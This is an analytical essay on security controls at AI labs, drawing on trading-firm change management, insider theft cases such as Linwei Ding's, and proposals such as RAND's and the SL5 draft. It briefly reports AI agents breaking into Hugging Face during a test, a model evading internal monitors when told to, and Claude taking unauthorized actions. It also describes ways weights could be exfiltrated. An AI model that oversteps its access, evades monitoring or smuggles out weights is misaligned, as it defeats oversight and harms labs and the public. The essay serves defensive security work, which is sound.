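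OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published on May 28 to meet Californian and European requirements, keeps the multi-party approval for weights and adds encryption, detailed logging and continuous monitoring. OpenAI also screens employees and contractors and limits how quickly anyone can query the weights through an interface. The framework does not mention code review or specify which attackers the controls should withstand. In April 2025, the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already asked OpenAI to state which attackers it did and did not plan to resist, as Anthropic does. Anthropic's list has uncomfortable gaps, which readers can criticise only because Anthropic published it.

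In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that act on their own) compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI then stopped its most advanced models from running code in its research clusters and decided case by case which workloads could resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stronger isolation for any workload that runs model-written code, and fewer standing privileges.

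The same post sets a deadline for responding to alarms, which Knight did not have. If OpenAI's monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. But OpenAI also allows up to 30 minutes to issue the alert, so a dangerous run might continue for an hour, longer than Knight's entire incident. Anthropic's monitor for evaluations acts faster because it blocks the action before anyone has to decide.

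OpenAI estimated that monitoring on this scale added roughly 20% to the computing power used by the monitored activity. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the company's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, could sometimes evade the internal monitors when testers told it to try.

On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced better encryption and protection for weights, and a pause on any Astra work that fell short of the new requirements. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tighter access to Astra's checkpoints, the copies of the weights that a lab saves during training. Staff could not use the model widely until new tests showed that it behaved acceptably. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that a large training run restarted on August 28 under the new rules. All three documents are OpenAI's own accounts, and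 *Path to Astra* does not cover code review or who may open the weights.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, has a Frontier Safety Framework that recommends stronger security for weights as models reach more dangerous capabilities. For production code, Google has described an internal check called Binary Authorization for Borg, which verifies that software and its configuration have been reviewed before they run in Google's data centres. If the check also covers the prompts of Google's chatbot, it should block an edit like the one at xAI. These descriptions also come from the company itself.

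### Live systems, research and weights

The labs' rules differ depending on what they protect. All the entries below rest on the labs' own accounts.

| Lab | Live code and prompts | Research and training | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Review of prompt changes, which someone circumvented in May 2025 | Outside the scope of its May 2025 statement | Outside the scope of its May 2025 statement |
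| Anthropic | Extra review of some sensitive code; automated review of infrastructure changes | Fresh review of repaired training environments; isolated workloads | Second person's approval, expiring access, limits on outgoing data |
| OpenAI | Several approvals for infrastructure code in 2024; no mention of code review in the 2026 framework | Isolation; clearance of each workload after July 2026 | Several approvals, encryption, logging |

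Anthropic and OpenAI control where a research experiment runs and what it can reach, much as trading firms let researchers work freely on a copy of the market. Neither lab describes a rule that a second person must approve each experiment. Anthropic's environments are the exception, because they feed directly into a model that the company will release.

The rules for weights are the strictest and the easiest to compare. Both companies require a second approval and restrict outgoing traffic. The rules for production code are harder to judge. OpenAI left its 2024 description of them out of the framework it wrote for regulators, though this doesn't show that it has dropped the practice. If a bank left its release procedure out of the documents it gave the FCA, the regulator would probably ask about it.

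### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 1, 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by outsiders or insiders. The law does not draw Anthropic's distinction between basic and sophisticated insiders.

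But SB 53, unlike RTS 6, lets a company choose its own controls and then holds it to what it published. It is harder to catch a lab breaking a vague framework, so the law may give cautious lawyers a reason to promise less. The state's attorney general enforces the law, and the penalty is up to $1 million per violation, according to TensorFeed. That maximum is a twelfth of what Knight paid the SEC and very little compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

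OpenAI signed the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in 2025, according to CIO Dive. Companies can use the Code to document how they meet the EU's AI Act. METR (2025) wrote a sample framework for a hypothetical lab, based mainly on the Code's safety and security chapter. The sample framework calls for encrypting unreleased weights, limiting unmonitored access to them inside the company, and taking measures against insider threats. OpenAI's framework addresses similar topics.

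In METR's version, these protections apply only if the model is at least as capable as some model whose weights anyone can download. This makes sense for theft, because a thief gains little by stealing a model weaker than a free alternative, but it makes less sense for tampering. If a bank used a modest closed model to screen payments, someone who altered the model's weights could harm the bank just as much whether or not better models were available to download.

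Neither the Californian law nor the Code has yet led to a published inspection like the FCA's review of ten trading firms. Until audits under Illinois's SB 315 begin in 2028, the public will usually have only a lab's word that two people must approve each request for the weights.

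## Google and xAI: secrets and departing employees at AI companies

Outsiders usually know a company's controls only from the company's own descriptions. A criminal trial can reveal more, because security staff have to explain under oath what they missed. Google's security staff did this in January 2026, when federal prosecutors in San Francisco tried Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, for taking secrets about the company's AI computing systems.

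### What Ding took

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software that makes chips run AI models efficiently. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described technology for training models, including Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics chips, its fast network cards and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. The charges did not mention model weights.

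The totals in the court papers and press reports vary because they count different things. The US Department of Justice's first indictment, *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), mentions more than 500 files, and its *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National*, issued a year later, mentions more than 1,000. The Wire China reported from the trial that Ding had uploaded over 14,000 pages. The government said that 2,425 of them, about a sixth, contained trade secrets.

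In June 2022, weeks after the first upload, a Beijing start-up called Rongshu offered to make Ding its chief technology officer. He spent the next winter in China and joined Rongshu's meetings with investors while still employed by Google. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, to build software for managing AI supercomputers. That November he presented it to investors in Beijing at an event run by MiraclePlus, a start-up incubator. A company document said of Google's platform that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". He did not tell Google about either company.

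### How Google found out

Google limited these secrets to staff whose work required them, logged file transfers and had analysts look for suspicious behaviour. Ding had access because his job covered the material. A member of Google's security team testified that the way he copied it removed the details that monitoring software used to recognise confidential documents. Google also compared where employees scanned their badges with where they logged in, but it did not flag the mismatch when an intern scanned Ding's badge at his California office while Ding was in China.

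Google's tools recorded six million uploads and downloads a day. If software raised an alarm for one in 10,000, investigators would have 600 alarms to check every day. Software that added up each person's transfers over a year would raise far fewer, since few employees need to send a thousand work files to a personal account.

Google noticed when Ding uploaded another 66 files in early December 2023. An investigator called him on December 8. Ding said he had no other job and signed a statement that he had deleted all the confidential information he held, and the investigator closed the case. Google had logs of his earlier uploads but didn't find them until three weeks later, after an outsider told the company about the Beijing presentation. The Justice Department says Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned on December 26, and so after he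 signed the statement. If Google had searched his past transfers when it called him, it would probably have prevented that download. The New Jersey trading firm had likewise accepted Yihao Ben Pu's assurance that he was taking no code.

Google suspended his network access within about an hour of receiving the tip and locked his laptop the next morning. The FBI searched his home on January 6, 2024, more than nineteen months after the first upload and a day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

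### The verdict and the sentence

On January 29, 2026, the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, the more serious offence of stealing secrets for a foreign government. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts but upheld the others, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He ruled that the evidence did not show that, during the months he was copying the secrets, Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit.

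Some of the most damaging evidence dates from months after the uploads that the charges covered. In late 2023, Ding met a state-owned company and applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai. On this reading, someone who takes secrets for his own career and looks for a government backer afterwards may be guilty only of theft. The Justice Department is appealing, according to AP's *China opposes US sanctions on five firms linked to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and so is Ding, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

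Ding's lawyer told the jury that Ding "never used" the secrets and "never transferred them", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026). Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent the secrets to anyone or opened the notes after uploading them. A defence expert thought it implausible that anyone could rebuild Google's system from the notes. Ding had claimed in his slides that he could. Both had an interest in what they said, since Ding was raising money at the time and the expert was testifying for him.

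On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison and two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay about $189,000 in restitution and a fine, which Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* puts at $25,000 and Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, at $2,500. The standard range was zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, and the judge thought it too lenient. The range depends heavily on the victim's loss, as it did for Pu, so such a low range suggests that the court could attribute little or no loss to the theft. Anthony Levandowski, who took secrets from Google's self-driving car project and pleaded guilty to one count, was sentenced to 18 months, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. President Trump pardoned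 him in January 2021.

On October 19 the State Department also imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three MiraclePlus affiliates, which US courts could not easily reach. MiraclePlus denied investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*, but the first indictment describes a signed agreement that gave a MiraclePlus affiliate 7% of Zhisuan.

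### xAI's suits against Li and OpenAI

Ding worked for other companies while Google was paying him. AI labs more often have to worry about engineers who resign and join a nearby competitor. In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, an early engineer on its Grok chatbot, in federal court in San Francisco. It alleged that he had accepted a job at OpenAI, sold about $7 million of xAI shares and copied confidential files to a personal device days before he resigned. In September Judge Rita Lin temporarily barred him from working on generative AI for OpenAI or another competitor while xAI made sure he no longer had its information.

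Later that month xAI sued OpenAI itself, alleging that it was hiring xAI's staff to get its secrets, including source code and methods for building data centres quickly. OpenAI denied this and called the suit harassment by Elon Musk, xAI's founder. In February 2026 Judge Lin dismissed the complaint but allowed xAI to file a revised one. She ruled that xAI had accused its former employees of misconduct but had not plausibly alleged any by OpenAI, such as telling them to take secrets or using what they brought. Her two rulings did not settle what Li took or whether anyone at OpenAI saw it.

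Showing that an employee copied a file is much easier than showing that his new employer used it. The best evidence of use would be in OpenAI's code, which xAI could inspect only if its complaint survived long enough for the court to order disclosure. Jane Street traded in the same market as its former staff and could point to a fall in its own profits, but when a rival lab's next model improves, an outsider can rarely tell which technique was responsible.

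### Non-competes in California and London

Trading firms in New York or London can often make a departing employee wait before joining a competitor. California law has voided nearly all non-competes since 1872, and since 2024 it has expressly covered those signed in other states. A lab there can offer a departing engineer paid leave, but it would struggle to stop one who wanted to join a competitor immediately.

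California courts also reject the doctrine of inevitable disclosure, the argument that a new job would make someone use his old employer's secrets even if he didn't mean to. Federal trade secret law similarly lets a judge put conditions on someone's new job only if there is evidence of threatened misuse, and not merely because of what the person knows. The order against Li fits this rule because xAI alleged that he had copied files. If he had only remembered the same ideas, xAI would have had a far weaker case for keeping him out of OpenAI.

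When Rongshu's chairman asked Ding whether material on Google's internal site was confidential, Ding replied that the documents were, but that knowledge was not confidential once someone had left the job. That is true of general skill, but a specific trade secret remains protected even if a former employee has memorised it. Proving that he used it is difficult, though.

Labs in California therefore rely on confidentiality agreements, the threat of lawsuits, and pay. Employees typically receive shares over several years and lose any they have not yet received if they leave. A rival can make up the loss, as it can with deferred pay at trading firms. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered some researchers packages worth over $100 million.

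Google DeepMind, based in London, can also use non-competes. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that the company was holding some British AI staff to non-competes of up to a year, with pay. Google said that it used them selectively. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind researcher who had moved to Microsoft, publicly urged people not to sign them. Even with pay, a year away can set a researcher back, because the field changes so fast that some of what they know will be out of date when they return.

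### RAND on algorithmic insights

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), from the American research organisation RAND, examines how labs could protect know-how of this kind. It extends RAND's 2024 report on model weights and defines insights as the techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Much of what Ding took probably falls outside this definition, because the 2026 report treats computing power as a separate input, although his documents also covered software for running models.

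A lab can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but an insight may exist in code, documents, chat messages and several people's memories, so securing one copy leaves the others exposed. Some of the most valuable insights are also small enough to pass on in a casual conversation. Researchers give the transformer, the design behind modern language models, as an example. They found no strong link between an insight's value and how hard it is to steal.

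By one estimate, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, a developer with a year's worth of new techniques would need only about 10,600 chips for work that would otherwise take 30,000. The estimate combines many discoveries, most of them public, so one stolen technique would save much less. Labs also can't use it to decide how long departing employees should wait before joining a competitor, because it measures how fast the whole field improves. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some techniques stay valuable for weeks and others for years.

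A thief can run stolen weights at once but needs chips, data and engineers to use a stolen insight, which can then improve every later model the thief trains. Zhisuan had only a few employees and was looking for customers. If an advanced chip costs $25,000, the chips alone for the ten-thousand-chip system Ding advertised would cost $250 million. A large Chinese technology company could have done far more with the same documents.

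The framework has five security levels, each matched to a more capable attacker. The first two are ordinary good practice and impose little burden. Level three adds formal classification of information, programmes to detect disloyal employees, divided networks and checks on suppliers. Levels four and five involve isolated buildings shielded against electronic eavesdropping, vetting to government standards, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. A lab might need government help to reach these two levels. The levels for insights are in addition to protection for the weights, and a lab can reasonably aim higher for one than for the other. Each lab decides which insights deserve protection.

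From level two upwards, the main principle is compartmentalisation, which means giving each person only the part of the secret that their work requires. This also limits what a departing employee can take. Suppose forty people work on a training recipe with five parts. A rival could get the whole recipe by hiring one of them if all forty know everything, but would need to hire at least five if each person knows only one part, and five resignations to the same competitor are easier to notice. Compartmentalisation hinders research, as it does at trading firms with walls between teams, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the conflict with productivity to be sharper for insights than for weights.

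Compartments resemble Millennium's pods, but RAND's evidence came mainly from outside trading. Twenty experts took part in a workshop in May 2025, before xAI's suits and Ding's trial. Their listed fields were security engineering, AI research, safety, and hardware and software security. The agreement between the two industries is therefore some evidence that compartments are a sensible response to secrets people can carry in their heads. The experts rated attacks through people as highly feasible even for the least capable attackers. Google's experience also shows that having a control from level three isn't enough, because one of its insider-threat analysts questioned Ding and let him go.

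### Comparing the thefts

| Case | What left the firm | How it left | Evidence that a competitor used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleynikov, Goldman Sachs | Trading code, mostly infrastructure | Copied files | Some code in his new firm's repository; no known earnings |
| Pu, Citadel | Predictions from trading models | Copied files | None; he traded for himself and lost money |
| Schadewald and Spottiswood, Jane Street | An options strategy, allegedly | Memory, allegedly | Disputed; settled without a trial |
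| Ding, Google | Designs for AI chips and supercomputers | Copied files | None presented at trial |
| Li, xAI | Confidential files, allegedly | Copied files, allegedly | Not adequately alleged, the judge ruled in February 2026 |

Ding's theft most resembles Aleynikov's. Both men took infrastructure that a start-up would otherwise need years to build, and both already had permission to read much of it. Goldman discovered Aleynikov's uploads within about three weeks, while Google took more than a year and a half to discover Ding's.

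No public lawsuit or prosecution appears to accuse a departing employee of taking a frontier model's weights. The known leaks of weights from AI companies came through outsiders. In 2023 someone posted Meta's LLaMA model online about a week after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers. In 2024 an employee of a Mistral customer leaked an early model that Mistral had supplied.

The size of model weights may partly explain the absence of cases in which departing employees took them. A model with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each fills a terabyte, about 31,000 times the 32 megabytes that the FBI first said Aleynikov had uploaded. Fewer employees can access weights than code, and an engineer changing jobs has little use for them, since the new employer has its own model and would have trouble explaining a copy of someone else's. A foreign government or a criminal group would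 have more use for the weights and less reason to reveal that it had them. The absence of cases is therefore better evidence that engineers moving between labs aren't taking weights than that spies aren't.

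## What a lab can copy from the trading firms

A lab in California can't make a departing engineer wait a year before joining a rival, as trading firms elsewhere often do, but it can copy most of the firms' technical controls. The failures at Knight Capital, Two Sigma and xAI, together with the British reviews, suggest five design rules.

A lab can check what leaves its systems as well as what enters them. Knight lost $460 million because nothing between its router and the exchanges could block orders above a total limit. The equivalent point at a lab is the network connection out of the machines that hold its weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) proposes using hardware to cap the data crossing that connection, so that the cap holds even if an attacker controls the software. The standard is a draft from a non-profit task force that wants labs to be able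 to resist the most capable states.

If 1,000 staff each draw a million tokens a day from a model, their output totals about 4 gigabytes, at roughly four bytes per token. A cap of 5 gigabytes a day would not restrict them, and a thief who used the whole allowance would need 200 days to copy a terabyte of weights. Thiergart and colleagues also suggest removing the model's reasoning before its answers cross the boundary. If reasoning makes up nine-tenths of the text, the cap could fall to half a gigabyte and the theft would take more than five years. This works only while the weights are much larger than the output that staff need.

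A lab can sort changes by their possible consequences. The FCA's 2021 review describes routine changes that firms approve in advance. DORA's *Streamlining change approval*, from a research programme on how companies build software, lists treating all changes equally as a common mistake, because it leaves reviewers no time to concentrate on the changes that need close attention.

A lab should put parameters and prompts under the same rule as code. Two Sigma protected its code but left its parameters in an open database, and someone at xAI changed Grok's behaviour by editing a few sentences of instructions. The rule should also cover training environments, training-run settings and network rules.

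A lab can check that actual changes match the approved ones, for example by comparing the code a job is running with the code its reviewer saw, and a machine's connections with the ones it is supposed to have. Knight never compared its eight servers with the release it had approved.

An approver should be able and free to reject a change. The staff who handled Two Sigma's tickets made the edits without reviewing them, and some British change boards rejected nothing in a year. An approver needs time, enough knowledge to understand the request, and no stake in its success. DORA warns that people far removed from a change may not understand what it will do, but a close teammate may share the author's deadline. A colleague from a neighbouring team is a fair compromise. The American standards that Thiergart and colleagues build on also suggest rotating the pairs, which makes collusion harder.

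Nobody should need a second person's approval to stop something. Knight's technology team had no guidance on when to disconnect. A lab can let any engineer on duty halt a job or cut off access alone, and require two people to restart the job or restore access.

### An invented example: 200 jobs a day

Suppose a team of 40 people at an AI lab starts 200 research jobs a day. If a colleague spent ten minutes reviewing each job, the reviews would take about 33 hours of staff time a day, or the full working day of more than four people. Reviewers with that workload would soon approve jobs without reading them.

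The team sorts its jobs instead, as a trading firm sorts changes. Of the 200, 188 clean data, draw charts, or train and test small models on machines that can't reach the frontier weights or outside networks. Someone reviewed the limits on those machines once, so these jobs have a standing approval and start immediately. The other 12 need review by a second person. On a typical day, five of them load frontier weights to test or adjust the model, four change training code that other teams share, and three change a network rule, perhaps to download a dataset. At ten minutes each, the 12 reviews take two hours.

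The scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to machines, sets each job's class based on the files, accounts and network routes the job requests, so the researcher doesn't choose it. If a job submitted as routine requests a file in the weights store, the store blocks the request and the scheduler sends the job to a reviewer. A researcher who mislabels a job by mistake has a short wait, and mislabeling one on purpose doesn't get around the review.

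In ten minutes, a reviewer can read fifty lines of code and check that a job will write out a table of scores and not a copy of the weights. That isn't long enough to judge a new training method, so the reviewer should check only whether the job could copy, alter or expose something it has no reason to touch. Some changes to shared training code will need longer. If two of the twelve took an hour each, the day's total would rise to 3 hours and 40 minutes.

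The saving depends on the number of reviewed jobs staying small. If AI agents helped the team start 2,000 jobs a day in the same proportions, 120 would need review by a second person, which would take 20 hours. The lab would then have to stop reviewing some jobs individually, for example by writing a fixed set of tests that researchers may run on the weights and reviewing those tests once.

### Sorting by what a job can read and send

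Two Sigma gave a lighter review to changes that it expected to have little effect on a model. That suits a firm worried about bad trades, because a small change in a forecast usually causes a small change in the orders. It doesn't work for theft, because a program that copies the weights doesn't change the model and would fall below any threshold based on effect. To catch theft, a lab has to check what a job can read and where it can send data.

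| Job | Effect on a model | What the job can read or reach | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score the frontier model on a maths test | None | All the weights | Second person |
| Retrain a small model on public text | Large | Public data only | Standing approval |
| Change one line of shared training code | Possibly large, in the next frontier model | Later runs that hold the weights | Second person |
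| Open a route to a website that hosts datasets | None | An outside network | Second person |

The effect of a change still matters when the change feeds into a model the lab will release, which is one reason edits to shared training code need review. The lab therefore needs both tests, but a trading firm's change control usually includes only the test based on effect.

A job is most dangerous when it can both read secrets and send data out. A job that can read the weights but can't send anything out is fairly safe, and so is one that can reach the internet but can read only public data. If a researcher requests both kinds of access for one job, the scheduler could reject the request and require two jobs. The first would read the weights and write a short table of scores, and the second would read only that table and send it out.

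### How a job gets into the wrong class

Sorting by access fails when a job's real access differs from its recorded access. In the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, for example, a test environment was accidentally connected to the internet. The invented scheme would have put those tests in a class for machines without outside access. A short program that tried to reach an outside website before each test, and cancelled the test if it got through, would probably have found the mistake.

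A job can also change class without anyone editing it. A researcher might have standing approval for a job that reads a folder of experiment results. If a colleague later saves a copy of the frontier weights in that folder, the job can read the lab's most valuable file with the same permissions it had before. The lab can prevent this by attaching the restriction to the weights themselves, so that it applies to every copy wherever somebody saves it.

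Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that internal AI tools, such as coding assistants that can see most of a company's code, might show restricted information to people who have no right to it. A routine job that can't open a file could likewise get its contents through an assistant that can. The assistant should therefore run with the permissions of the person or job making the request.

Thiergart and colleagues describe attacks that get data out by combining individually authorised operations, and think that current AI chips lack ways to prevent them. For example, one job might write fragments of the weights into what looks like an error log, and another might have permission to send logs to an outside supplier. A reviewer who looked at each job separately could reasonably approve both. To catch this, the lab has to track what happens to the output of any job that has read the weights.

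A second person, preferably from outside the team, should have to approve any edit to the sorting rule itself, as with a trading firm's standing rules.

### What an auditor could test

The scheduler would record every job when it starts, including the person or agent that submitted it, a hash of the code and settings, the files and routes it requested, its class, and the version of the sorting rule in force. For reviewed jobs, it would add the approver's name, the time, and the decision. It should also record refusals, because otherwise nobody can tell whether approvers ever refuse a job. The storage and network systems would separately log what each job opened and sent. Nobody on the team should be able to edit any of these logs.

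An auditor would start from the storage log, for the same reason that the billing auditor starts from the release log. Each time anyone opened a weights file, there should be a matching approved job. The team starts 50,000 jobs over 250 working days, and 3,000 of them involve a second person. A program can match all 50,000 against the storage and network logs in an afternoon, so the auditor doesn't need to sample them.

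The auditor would also try to break the scheme. They could submit a job labeled routine that tries to open a dummy file in the weights store, or change a job's code after approval and see whether the job still starts. They could also submit a few requests that should be refused, as a firm might do to test its change board.

### Proposals and attempts at AI labs

The draft standard from Thiergart and colleagues is the closest published proposal to this scheme. It would keep the weights in enclaves, which are isolated groups of machines that run only code staff have tested and cryptographically signed. Outside the enclaves, researchers and AI models could run experiments without full human review, on confined machines with few privileges. This is roughly the split between the 12 jobs and the 188, although the whole network, including the part for routine experiments, would have no connection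 to the outside world.

Interactive coding, in which a researcher types a command, looks at the result and decides what to try next, would also be banned in the enclaves. People who study a model's internal workings often work this way. If a researcher tried 40 commands in a day and each needed ten minutes of testing and signing, the testing and signing would take nearly seven hours. A lab would need a good set of approved tools before imposing the ban, and researchers would still sometimes want a tool that nobody had written.

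Thiergart and colleagues thank security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI for their contributions, but note that the acknowledgement doesn't imply endorsement. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, reports that the team is building mock data centres in coordination with frontier labs. Nobody appears to have run a frontier lab's research under these rules yet.

Labs have also begun to sort their work by risk, mostly after something went wrong. In August 2026 OpenAI required its strictest safeguards for any workload involving Astra or its cyber models, and for other work related to hacking. Many workloads had to wait for staff to move them to the new environments, starting with safety and alignment research. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic had paused its higher-risk training environments for pre-release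 models for several weeks. By September most of the training had resumed, but some high-risk environments were waiting for a manual review or better monitoring tools.

Both companies sorted work by how dangerous the model or task was. That makes sense for deciding what to stop in an emergency, but it leaves gaps as a permanent rule. For example, an engineer may open a network route for a harmless project, and a thief may later use that route.

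### Whether the friction costs too much

Many people in AI would object that any friction is too much in a race, because a lab that makes its researchers wait may fall behind a less careful one, which will then build the most capable models. Nobody has measured how much the sorting would slow a lab down, so the best available evidence comes from ordinary software companies.

Research DORA published in 2019 supports part of the complaint. Companies that sent changes to an outside board or a senior manager delivered software more slowly, and the researchers found no evidence that fewer of their changes failed. Slow approval encourages teams to release work in large batches, which are more likely to break something. DORA therefore advises against adding a layer of approval after every failure. It recommends automated tests and review by colleagues while the work is under way, and considers these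 enough to satisfy rules on separation of duties.

Sorting changes by risk seems to avoid most of the drop in performance that comes with outside approval. *Management Practices for Software*, a set of study notes on the 2018 book *Accelerate*, summarises an earlier comparison of four approaches. Teams that needed outside approval for every change performed worse. Requiring it only for high-risk changes showed no significant relationship with performance. Teams that relied on peer review did better, but so did teams with no approval process.

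A lab shouldn't conclude from this that it can drop approval. The research measured how fast teams delivered software and how often it broke, not theft. A team with no approvals might do very well on both measures while an employee copied its code every night. Goldman's programmers presumably did well on them in the week Sergey Aleynikov left with some of the firm's code. The findings are also correlations, so good teams may simply need less supervision.

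The invented team's 40 people work about 320 hours a day in total. By a rough estimate, reviewing every job would take about 10% of that time, the slowdown that Leopold Aschenbrenner thought a country's labs could accept, while reviewing 12 jobs would take 0.6%. Waiting could take up more time than reviewing. If each of the 12 jobs waits two hours for an approver, and the researcher gets nothing useful done for half of that time, the team loses another 12 hours and the total rises to 4.4%. If an approver on duty answers within 15 minutes, the total is about 1.1%.

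These averages understate the delay for the most important projects. The 12 reviewed jobs include nearly all the work on the frontier model, and the steps of one project often have to happen in order. If a project had 60 reviewed steps in sequence, two-hour waits would delay it by 15 working days, while 15-minute waits would delay it by about two. Large jobs usually queue for chips, so reviewers can often finish before the machines are free. Paying a reviewer to be on duty all day is probably the cheapest way to address concerns about speed.

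Their argument is more convincing against stronger measures. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security to become noticeable in daily work at the third of their five levels and to reshape the whole organisation at the fourth and fifth. The experts they consulted generally accepted that the threat was real and that strong security would be expensive, but they disagreed sharply about whether these levels were worth the expense for a particular organisation. That depends on what its secrets are worth and who wants them.

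Labs have already accepted some friction. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that getting AI safety right "is more important than any company's momentum". OpenAI accepted this overhead after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, so its decision is better evidence of what a lab will accept after an incident than before one.

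Competition may still push labs to spend too little on security. Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that market forces won't solve the problem alone, even though AI companies have strong reasons to protect their intellectual property. RAND researchers found that government agencies and industry bodies had imposed common security standards on the nuclear, chemical and health care industries because they believed the market would not produce enough protection. A common standard would also keep competition among domestic labs even, as Zvi Mowshowitz argued. A foreign rival would not be bound by it, but on the invented figures a well-staffed review would give that rival an advantage of only about 1%.

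## Where the comparison breaks down

A lab can borrow a trading firm's controls only where the two have the same problem. They differ in at least seven ways. Five make the lab's job harder, and one, the size of the weights, makes it easier. The seventh, how long the secret stays valuable, makes the job harder in some respects and easier in others.

### Where the harm happens

A bad trading strategy can lose money only by sending orders, so a limit at the firm's gateway caps the loss. At an AI lab, a research job that reads the weights already has access to what needs protecting, and a thief can steal them if the job can write a file that someone can take out of the lab.

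A trading order also specifies a share, a price and a quantity in a fixed form, so a program can check each against a limit. A research job can write any kind of file, and someone could hide pieces of the weights in the last decimal places of a table of test scores. A lab's exit check can easily measure how much data is leaving, but it can't easily tell what the data contains.

The closest equivalent to a gateway is a narrow interface between researchers and the weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) describes three kinds. The first allows only a few approved functions, such as sending in text and receiving the model's answer. The second lets researchers run any code but limits the amount of output. The third gives them free use of the weights in a room with no outside connections, where security staff keep out storage devices.

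A lab has to approve functions carefully, because even one that returns a single weight per call could let a program copy a whole model by calling it a trillion times. RAND also warned that popular software for debugging models and studying how they work internally fits none of the three interfaces, because it gives the user the full weights. A lab would have to replace tools that its researchers rely on, whereas a trading firm can add a gateway without changing how anyone does research.

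The gateway is no help to trading firms against theft either, as Sergey Aleynikov's upload from Goldman Sachs showed.

### Whether anyone can undo it

The damage at Two Sigma was financial, so the firm largely repaired it by repaying $165 million to the funds that had lost out. Nobody can recall model weights once they have been copied, as the leak of Meta's LLaMA showed.

A court can order a named thief to hand over his drives, but that helps only if nobody else has a copy. A model's size also gives some protection. The US telecommunications agency NTIA observed that large models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which affects how well legal measures such as takedown requests can limit their spread. But eight AI chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each could hold a stolen 1.4-terabyte model, and a criminal group could rent or buy that many. A takedown would keep the model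 from casual users but do little to stop the people a lab most fears.

A trading firm can tolerate some controls that act late. The altered models at Two Sigma cost some funds about $375,000 a day, so a check that found the change a day later would have been a good one. If a lab discovers a theft a day after the last of the file has left, it may be better able to catch the thief and protect the next model, but it can't undo the copying. Controls on weights have to block a transfer first and investigate it afterwards. An emergency route that leaves review until the next morning is suitable for fixing a broken billing program but not for copying weights.

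### Whether anyone notices

Trading firms get daily but imperfect feedback on their mistakes from their profits and losses. Gains helped hide the changes at Two Sigma for 21 months, though anyone who examined the forecasts could have seen that they were odd.

A theft of weights changes nothing that a lab normally measures, such as model performance or revenue. Several national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. A lab that has never found a theft can't tell from that alone whether its controls have prevented theft or its detection has missed it.

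A lab can produce some feedback on purpose. RAND suggested running software beside the weights that constantly tries to contact the outside world, with any successful attempt treated as an alarm. It also suggested leaving a fake copy of the weights on a server that nobody has a reason to open, though many of the experts thought such traps ineffective.

These tests find only the routes that somebody thought to test, and they don't detect bribed employees. Colleagues sometimes notice something wrong, though. In a US Defense Department report cited by RAND, people had seen worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40% of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data. A lab therefore needs an easy way for staff to report such behaviour and someone to follow up the reports.

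### How big the asset is

Limits on outbound data protect model weights better than trading code because weights files are much larger. If a network lets out 1 gigabyte a day, a 1-terabyte weights file would take 1,000 days to leave, while the 32 megabytes of trading code that the FBI first said Aleynikov had uploaded would take about 46 minutes. A limit low enough to protect Goldman's code in this way would have blocked ordinary work.

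Closed labs rarely publish the size of their models, so the best public guide is the size of open-weight models. The investor Tunguz lists Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, at 2.8 trillion parameters, and a preview of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 at 2.4 trillion. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes.

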